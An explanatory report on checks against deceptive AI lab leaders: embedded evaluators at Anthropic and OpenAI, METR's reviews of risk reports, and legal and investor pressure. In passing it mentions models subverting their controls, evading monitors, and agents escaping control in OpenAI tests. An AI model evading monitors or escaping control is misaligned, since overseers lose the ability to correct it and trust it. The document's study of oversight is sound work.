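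EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian article that quotes Anthropic at length, describes the publication terms. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

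These terms apply to METR, which mainly studies whether AI systems could escape human control. A failed biological weapons test would more naturally fall to SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that also works with Anthropic. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether models try to subvert the controls on themselves or their successors, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to review OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it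 for succeeding at tasks. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its four evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools close to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | The internal resources each assignment needs |
| Choice of questions | METR assesses Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices | Each evaluator agrees a scope with OpenAI; METR sets its own priorities within one training run |
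| Publication | No veto; redactions in set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
| Payment | METR takes no fee but gets free use of Anthropic's models | METR takes no fee |
| Length | Amodei promised "ongoing" access | Four months for Apollo, six weeks for Transluce |

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on how evaluators may use information from staff. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's explanation of them. If an engineer tells Apollo that managers dropped a test after a bad result, Apollo can publish this only after OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, for instance from the logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

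This rule sensibly guards against evaluators relying too heavily on second-hand claims, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. A formal confirmation would also give investigators a specific statement to check later. But a deceptive leader could use the rule to reduce a damaging disclosure to a note that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. Staff may not volunteer much anyway, since OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had been METR's contact at the company.

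Altman had promised "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees that the pilot falls short, though he welcomes the choice of evaluators and the questions they will study. He thinks Goodfire's assignment looks more like contract work, and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion.

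OpenAI can reasonably start with a limited pilot, because outsiders with broad access to its systems could leak its secrets or be hacked. METR had two security incidents in 2026, though it believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. But narrow assignments protect a deceptive leader better than redactions do, because readers can learn that OpenAI has redacted something, while an evaluator may never discover a problem outside its assignment.

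### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports give some idea of how well this approach works. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in the company's models was low as of July. According to the report, the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and safeguards such as monitoring would probably limit the harm from some kinds of misbehaviour.

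Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had agreed to the review before METR's team received employee-like access, and based it only on the internal version of Anthropic's report. Anthropic could veto or redact the review but did neither. METR changed some wording and clarified a few points after hearing from Anthropic, but kept its conclusions.

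METR's best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do catastrophic harm. It put much less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. A chief executive who told the board only that METR agreed would be telling the truth, but the directors might wrongly assume that METR trusted the safeguards. They might then approve a more capable model, even though METR's main reason for agreeing might not apply to it.

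The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public one. Jurkovic and colleagues thought, based on these examples, that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had good reasons to withhold them, since examples of what a monitor misses could help someone evade it. Still, a careful outsider who read only the public report would have been too reassured, even if everything in it was true.

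METR found a similar difference between the public and private versions of Anthropic's report on how much AI had sped up its research. The public version said the speedup was considerable, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

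This is weak evidence of deception, because the public statement matched Anthropic's central estimate and Anthropic itself gave METR the private report. But the number mattered for safety because AI that speeds up AI research could make models dangerous sooner than anyone has prepared for. Anthropic's safety framework includes an early warning threshold for this speedup. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed that threshold.

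METR investigated much more deeply for that review than it had in October. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR employees worked on it for eleven weeks. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

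The public can't check most of the reasoning behind that estimate. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, a much broader right than the one it had announced three weeks earlier. The work began in August, which may explain why the older terms applied.

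METR could say that the redactions existed and describe roughly what they covered. Readers must then trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but others still can't catch METR's mistakes. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the labs.

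A smaller example shows why checking details can be useful. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report that summarised a staff survey on how far AI could automate research and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of evidence from outside the report, such as its own tests of the model. Anthropic planned to revise the report, and METR published its original review alongside an updated one, so readers can see what was wrong with Anthropic's first version.

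### Auditors and bank examiners

Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners whom regulators station at the largest banks. The comparison is fair on daily access, but unlike bank examiners, METR gets its powers from Anthropic rather than from the law.

| | Financial auditor | Resident bank examiner | Embedded evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right to be there | Listed companies must have one | The law gives regulators entry | The lab's invitation |
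| Common standard | Accounting and auditing rules | Banking rules | None that all labs share |
| If managers withhold records | Can refuse to approve the accounts | Can demand them and question officers under oath | Can say so publicly, if its agreement allows |
| Duty to report serious wrongdoing | To the directors, and in some cases to the SEC | To the regulator | Usually none in law |
| If the work ends early | A listed company must announce that its auditor has left | The bank can't end it | The lab may not have to say anything |

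The lack of a common standard may be the hardest gap to fill, because without one METR can usually say only that an argument is weak. Cotra thinks labs' claims about losing control of AI are still too vague to verify or disprove, and that evaluators should focus on producing new evidence. She is probably right about broad judgments such as "the risk is low", but embedded evaluators can already check narrower claims, such as which version of a model passed a test and when.

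The right to leave publicly also matters. When an American listed company loses its auditor, it must file a notice within four business days disclosing any recent disagreements with the auditor, who then says whether the notice is accurate. In early 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which a company could withdraw silently. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* acknowledges that METR's relationships with the companies shaped the exercise and that the report left out some unflattering claims, and it calls for clearer standards on what evaluators disclose. A silent exit would help a deceptive leader, because nobody outside would know that an evaluator had started to ask difficult questions.

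The blogger SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff and isn't really independent, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks the independence rules for auditors would probably disqualify METR.

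Gyges is right about METR's authority, but the criticism of its independence is less convincing. Enron's auditor, Andersen, depended on Enron for large fees, whereas METR accepts no payment for its assessments, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. Donors fund METR, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. It depends on labs for access, so it has some reason to avoid annoying them. But its October review was harsh, and Anthropic let METR publish it despite having the power to block it.

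Even examiners with full legal powers can miss a lot. *The New York Times* reported in 2012 that about 110 federal examiners were working inside JPMorgan Chase, but none in the investment office where traders were running up losses that eventually exceeded $6 billion. A Senate inquiry later found that the bank had told its regulator very little about those trades. METR has six people at Anthropic, so it too will have to leave most of the company unexamined.

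Bank examiners also keep their findings confidential, while METR publishes its own. This partly makes up for METR's lack of authority, because directors, reporters and attorneys general can act on the findings.

### Which deceptions evaluators would catch

METR would probably catch a false account of a test in its own field. If Anthropic announced that a model had failed to evade its monitors when it had succeeded, a METR employee could read the log, ask the engineer which version the lab had tested, and repeat the test. To maintain the lie, a chief executive would have to alter the records and persuade several engineers to mislead people they saw every day, a risk that would deter most executives.

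The evaluators can check only some of a lab's claims, so it matters who chooses which ones. Suppose a risk report makes 20 factual claims, one of which is false, and the evaluators trace five to the original records. If they pick the five at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the false one. If the lab publishes four such reports, each with one false claim, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.75⁴, or about 68%. But if the chief executive can influence which five they check, the chance could fall to zero. Random checks would be easier at Anthropic than at OpenAI, where evaluators have narrower assignments.

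Outside evaluators might well miss a lie told only to the board. METR has roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, who wouldn't normally read board papers or the chief executive's email. Its staff could know that a model had failed a test without knowing that the directors believed it had passed. For the same reason, they would struggle to show that the chief executive knew a claim was false. A lab could easily fix the first problem by sending its evaluators every safety paper that goes to the board and letting them speak to the independent directors without managers present.

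A project that nobody tells the evaluators about is even harder for them to find. If a chief executive had a small team secretly train a model without the usual safeguards, the evaluators couldn't ask for its logs because they wouldn't know it existed, and most of the lab's staff might not know either.

Training an advanced model takes a lot of computing power, however, so evaluators could look for computing time that nobody has accounted for. If a lab's chips ran for 100 million hours in a month and the known projects used 88 million, someone would have to explain the other 12 million. METR has already examined data on computing power and headcount at Anthropic, though for a different purpose. A dishonest executive could disguise the missing hours as ordinary customer use, so the evaluators would also need the cloud companies' own records, much as Wirecard's auditor needed confirmation from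 the banks. This method would be less likely to detect a small project, or one that put an existing model to a dangerous new use.

Access is also of little use to evaluators who don't know what to look for. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests mattered too. If METR publishes its method, a second evaluator can repeat a test and check whether the first made a mistake or went easy on the lab.

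### Levels of assurance

"METR agrees that the risk is low" could describe either the October review, which relied on one document, or the November review, which drew on eleven weeks of work inside the company. Accountants avoid this confusion by stating how much assurance they give. In a full audit, they give reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of serious misstatements, while in a limited review they do fewer checks and say only that they found no reason to think the accounts were wrong.

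Several researchers have proposed similar grades for AI. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) considers how outsiders could check whether a lab follows its own safety framework. It describes minimal, more ambitious and comprehensive versions of such a review, which differ in who conducts it, what they see and how much they publish.

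*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and many co-authors, defines four AI Assurance Levels. At the lowest level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time. At the highest, they check the company continuously, using methods designed to work even if it is trying to deceive them. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

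The top level matters most against a deceptive leader, but nobody yet knows how to reach it. Auditors would need records that the lab can't alter, a way to confirm that they have seen every large project, and enough staff to keep checking. At the lower levels, they depend more on what the company gives them, so they could be wrong if the chief executive has falsified it.

Grades could also make things worse if a lab advertised a high grade for an audit that covered only one model, while its riskiest work fell outside the audit. So an evaluator should state the scope next to the grade, along with any records the lab refused to provide. If a chief executive tells the board that outsiders have confirmed a safety claim, the directors could ask to read the evaluator's statement before they vote on the release.

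## Legal penalties and investor pressure

An embedded evaluator who catches a chief executive lying about a test can publish the finding but can't fine the company or remove anyone. Courts and regulators have stronger powers. Several governments have recently passed laws requiring AI companies to disclose safety information, and older laws on directors' duties and the sale of shares also apply. Most of these rules help only after an employee, a reporter or an outside investigator has revealed the facts.

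### California's ban on false safety statements

California's SB 53 bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. The law, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), exempts a statement that was "made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

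Because the exemption requires both good faith and reasonableness, California can win without proving that the speaker knew a statement was false, which makes its case much easier to prove. Suppose a chief executive announces that a model passed its biological weapons test when it had failed. If she knew it had failed, she did not act in good faith. If she believed it had passed but had never looked at the results, her belief was probably unreasonable, and the company would still have broken the law. The word "misleading" should also cover a literally true statement such as "the biology testing is complete".

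The ban is less useful when the chief executive misleads only the board. It isn't limited to public statements, but it applies to the developer, which is normally a company. A court might decide that a company hasn't made a statement when one of its officers misleads its own directors. The penalty is also paid by the company, not the chief executive.

Only the attorney general can sue for that penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. A bill analysis for the California Assembly lists amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and added the good-faith exemption. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing, which is about $1 million every eight minutes.

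A fine that small is unlikely to deter anyone by itself. Suppose a false claim lets a lab release a model a month early and earn an extra $100 million, and the state has a one-in-three chance of finding out and winning. The expected fine for one violation is about $333,000. To make the lie unprofitable, the fine would have to exceed $300 million, so the state would need to prove more than 300 separate violations. The bad publicity might cost the lab more than the fine.

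### How California has enforced the law so far

There seems to be no public record of a penalty under SB 53. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the group said OpenAI's own safety framework required. Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity risk. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It read the framework as requiring the extra safeguards for a model in that category only if the model could also work on its own for long periods. A lab writes its own framework, so vague wording can later give it a defence.

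*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state did not think the Hugging Face attack met SB 53's threshold for reporting an incident. Most reportable incidents must involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. A lab must also report a model that deceives it to get around the lab's controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. In August OpenAI, which had originally opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

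Press accounts of California's November lawsuit against OpenAI describe claims under two older laws. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) names the Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits fraudulent business practices, and the law on public nuisances. According to Xinhua, the state alleges that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when agents escaped its control in tests, but had made only 27 of them public.

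If those figures are right, the state's investigators learned of about three times as many incidents as the public did. That is good evidence that a state can establish facts a company hasn't published. It is weaker evidence of deception, because OpenAI might have considered many of the unpublished incidents too minor to publish or still been investigating them. In the complaint, the state calls OpenAI's safety promises deceptive. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) quotes a company spokesperson who said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major lab has identified.

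The older laws could also cost OpenAI more than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law sets a penalty of up to $2,500 per violation, and a court can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 per violation. California also wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. Such an order would constrain a lab more than a fine it could cover with minutes of revenue.

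Florida's suit against OpenAI and Altman shows how much a state may depend on evidence that others uncover. The suit has ten counts, four of them for deceptive and unfair trade practices, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. University of Auckland's *Is OpenAI putting profit over public safety?* (2026) says its account of Altman draws on the *New Yorker* investigation and on testimony from Musk's lawsuit. Reporters and a competitor's lawyers had therefore gathered much of this evidence before Florida used it.

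The advocacy group ARI had predicted this weakness. Its *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that the law provides no systematic way to check whether labs comply, so enforcement depends on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more hopeful. They describe SB 53 as a system in which labs are trusted to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while officials check it. Cuéllar, the former Anthropic trustee who now works for the company, co-wrote the paper.

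Two less prominent rules in SB 53 support the hopeful view. Large labs must send the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. This gives an official a chance to notice a problem before release, although the lab writes the summary. A lab that redacts a published safety document must also keep the full version for five years, so an investigator could compare what the lab knew with what it told the public.

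### New York, Europe and Congress

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The state amended it to follow SB 53 closely, but kept a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of SB 53's 15 days. The attorney general can sue over missing reports and false statements, for up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the labs. Illinois has passed a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

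The European Union has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and restrict the model's sale in Europe. It can also fine a company that gives it incorrect or misleading information, even through carelessness. If Anthropic kept earning $17 billion a quarter, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion.

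| Law | Maximum fine | How long Anthropic would take to earn it | Step it helps most |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes | Proof, because the state needn't show that the leader knew |
| RAISE Act | $3 million for a repeat violation | 23 minutes | Detection, through fast incident reports |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | $2,500 per violation, but $302 million in the Johnson & Johnson case | Under two days for the $302 million | Constraint, through court orders |
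| EU AI Act | 3% of annual worldwide revenue, or €15 million if that is higher | 11 days | Proof and constraint; detection too, if officials test the right model |

The Commission still has to choose which documents to request and which models to test. If a chief executive told only her directors that a model had passed, European officials would have no particular reason to ask for the board's papers. But if they did ask, she would have to hand them over or risk a far larger fine than any American state could impose under its AI safety law.

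Federal action has not displaced the state laws so far. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. A House draft would suspend state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026), Smith expects the differences between states to survive the midterm elections but thinks a federal standard could follow.

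A federal law could be stronger than the state laws it replaced. According to Stan, the Senate's September draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. That would add a constraint that SB 53 lacks. But officials who relied on the lab's own test results could still approve a dangerous model.

### Directors' duty to look for danger

Delaware law gives directors some reason to find out about dangers before anyone else does. In *Caremark* (1996), a Delaware judge held that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings important information to the board. Under later decisions, directors breach this duty if they set up no system, or if they have one and knowingly ignore its warnings.

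The Delaware Supreme Court applied the first of these in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, an ice cream company, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. According to the shareholder who sued, managers had for years received test results showing listeria in the company's plants but had not told the board. No board committee oversaw food safety, and the board minutes showed no regular discussion of it. The court called food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream, and let the case continue.

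A Delaware judge reached a similar decision about Boeing in 2021, after two crashes of its 737 MAX killed 346 people. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that employees' safety complaints had no regular route to the directors. The judge allowed the main claims to proceed. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid, and the company agreed to add a director with safety oversight experience.

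A court could well treat catastrophic risk as mission critical for a frontier lab. But OpenAI and Anthropic have board committees for safety, so their directors could probably show that they had tried to set up a system. If a chief executive lied to one of those committees, the directors would normally not be liable, because the duty doesn't require them to detect every deception.

The second kind of breach is more relevant here. Suppose an employee sends a director an anonymous message saying that a model failed its weapons test. Directors could be liable if the board knowingly ignores the message, so they have a personal reason to ask for the logs. The duty therefore helps mostly with detection. It also partly offsets Delaware's protection for directors who rely on what managers tell them, because that protection requires good faith.

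Plaintiffs seldom win these cases. The judge in *Caremark* called the claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law". Shareholders must show that directors acted in bad faith, which carelessness or foolishness does not by itself prove. They must also describe convincing evidence before they can question witnesses. Since 2025, Delaware has generally limited the documents that shareholders can inspect beforehand to formal records, such as minutes and papers given to the board. Those records could show what a chief executive told the directors, but shareholders would still need to get the test log from somebody else.

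The chief executive is an easier target than the directors. A Delaware judge ruled in a 2023 case about McDonald's that officers have oversight duties too, including a duty to report serious warnings to their superiors. An officer who knowingly misled the board would also breach the duty of loyalty. But the board usually decides whether the company sues its own chief executive, and if it refuses, a shareholder has to persuade a court that the directors can't judge the matter fairly. Shareholders in SpaceX, which owns xAI, may find it even harder to sue, because SpaceX is a Texas company and Texas lets listed companies require shareholders to own as much as 3% of the shares before suing on the company's behalf.

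### What a stock listing adds

Lying to investors is illegal whether or not a company's shares trade publicly. Theranos never listed its shares, yet a jury convicted Holmes of defrauding its investors. OpenAI's chief executive would therefore already risk prosecution by lying about safety to raise money. A listing adds several rules, which apply to the parent companies of Google DeepMind, Meta's lab and xAI, and have applied to Anthropic since November 2026.

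The strictest rule covers the registration statement that a company files before selling shares to the public. If it contains a material falsehood, people who bought those shares can sue the company without showing that anyone lied. They can also sue the directors, who generally avoid liability only if they show that they investigated the statement and reasonably believed it. A director of Anthropic who approved its registration statement without checking the safety claims in it would therefore risk their own money. For most later statements, investors who sue have to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true.

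The chief executive and finance chief must also certify every quarterly and annual report. They state that, as far as they know, the report contains no material falsehood, and that they have told the auditor and the audit committee about any fraud by managers with a significant role in the company's financial controls. Knowingly signing a false certificate can lead to ten years in prison, or twenty if it was wilful. The certificate mainly helps with proof, because it shows that the chief executive personally vouched for a specific document on a given date. It doesn't cover what she said at a board meeting or in a blog post. A listed company's audit committee must also accept anonymous complaints, though only about accounting and auditing.

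A listing also attracts short sellers, who have exposed many corporate frauds. In 2020 the short seller Hindenburg Research reported that a truck that appeared to drive under its own power in a video by Nikola, a developer of electric and hydrogen trucks, was actually rolling downhill. Trevor Milton, the company's founder, resigned within days. In 2022 a jury convicted him of fraud, and a judge later sentenced him to four years in prison. Milton maintained his innocence, and President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

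A short seller could likewise pay experts to test an AI lab's released models and interview former staff. This would be most useful against false claims about products the public can buy. Using an internal test log would be much riskier, because trading on a confidential document from an employee could be insider trading. Short sellers also have no reason to investigate a danger unless they think the news would lower the share price.

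### Whether investors would care

Most of these rules apply only to material falsehoods. American courts treat a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, they consider both how likely it is and how large its effect would be.

Suppose a lab worth $1 trillion hides the fact that one of its models failed a weapons test. If the failure has a 5% chance of keeping the lab's main product off the market, and that would cut the company's value by 20%, the expected loss is 1% of the company's value, or $10 billion. Many investors would want to know about that. But if the model was an experiment the lab never planned to sell, the failure might have little effect on the company's value, even if the model was just as dangerous to the public.

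Boeing again provides the closest precedent. After the first 737 MAX crash, Boeing said in a press release that the aircraft was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". The SEC found that Boeing already knew from an internal review that a flight-control system posed a safety problem, and that its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, had approved the release. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million and Muilenburg $1 million, without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC therefore treats some safety claims as material to investors, but it acted almost four years after the first crash, when the danger was no longer in doubt.

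A lab that kept quiet about a risk would be safer from investor lawsuits than one that made misleading statements about it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that investors can't use the main anti-fraud rule to sue over pure silence, only over an omission that makes another statement misleading. Vague assurances such as "we take safety seriously" are also hard to challenge. But an opinion can be misleading if the speaker doesn't hold it, or if she leaves out facts that undermine the basis an investor would expect it to have. If a chief executive said that the risk was low and didn't mention that most of the lab's testers disagreed, an investor could argue that she gave a misleading impression of how well founded her opinion was.

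Alphabet, which owns a frontier lab, has already been sued for leaving a known problem out of its reports to investors. In 2018 Google found a flaw that had exposed private data from its social network, Google+, and staff warned in an internal memo that disclosing it would attract regulators. In its next quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that its risks had not materially changed. The *Wall Street Journal* revealed the flaw that October. In 2021 an appeals court let a shareholder suit proceed, partly because a company can mislead investors by describing a danger as hypothetical when it has already happened. Alphabet settled for $350 million in 2024. By the same reasoning, a listed lab that warned that its agents "could" break into other companies' systems might mislead investors if it knew they already had.

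### What shareholders can do without the votes

Even well-informed shareholders may be unable to remove a deceptive leader. Anthropic's founders hold a narrow majority of the general vote, and founders also control Meta, Alphabet and SpaceX. The other shareholders can sue, complain publicly or sell. If enough of them sell, the share price falls, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money and pay staff in shares. That puts pressure on a founder but doesn't force them to leave.

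Shareholders may also have reasons to keep quiet. Suppose a fund owns 2% of a lab worth $1 trillion and learns that a safety claim is false. If publishing this cut the share price by 10%, the fund would lose $2 billion. It can't legally sell first if it learned the news in confidence from an insider, so it may prefer to say nothing and hope the lab fixes the problem. This may be one reason shareholders exposed so few of the frauds that Dyck and colleagues studied. Investors also pressed for Altman's return in 2023 and Huang's in 2026.

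Investors have more power before they hand over their money. A fund considering a large private investment in a lab could ask to see the original test results and request a written promise that the company has disclosed every serious incident. If the promise turned out to be false, the fund could sue for breach of contract, often without proving that the chief executive lied. Theranos's investors could have made similar demands, but some were afraid that Holmes would exclude them from the deal. Labs that need tens of billions of dollars for computing power may find it harder to turn away an investor who asks questions.

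### The White House accord

At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities after meeting President Trump. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes it as a four-point plan that focuses on independent audits and "robust internal controls". CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* calls the standards voluntary.

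The audits could help detect and prove deception if the labs give auditors enough access. But the accord adds no constraint, because regulators can't enforce a moral commitment. A lab that cancelled an audit after a bad result might face criticism from the White House and the press, but it would not be fined.

The accord could still have some legal effect through other laws. California could sue a lab that falsely told the public it had completed an independent audit. If a lab promised an audit in its published safety framework, skipping the audit would violate SB 53. The lab could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days.
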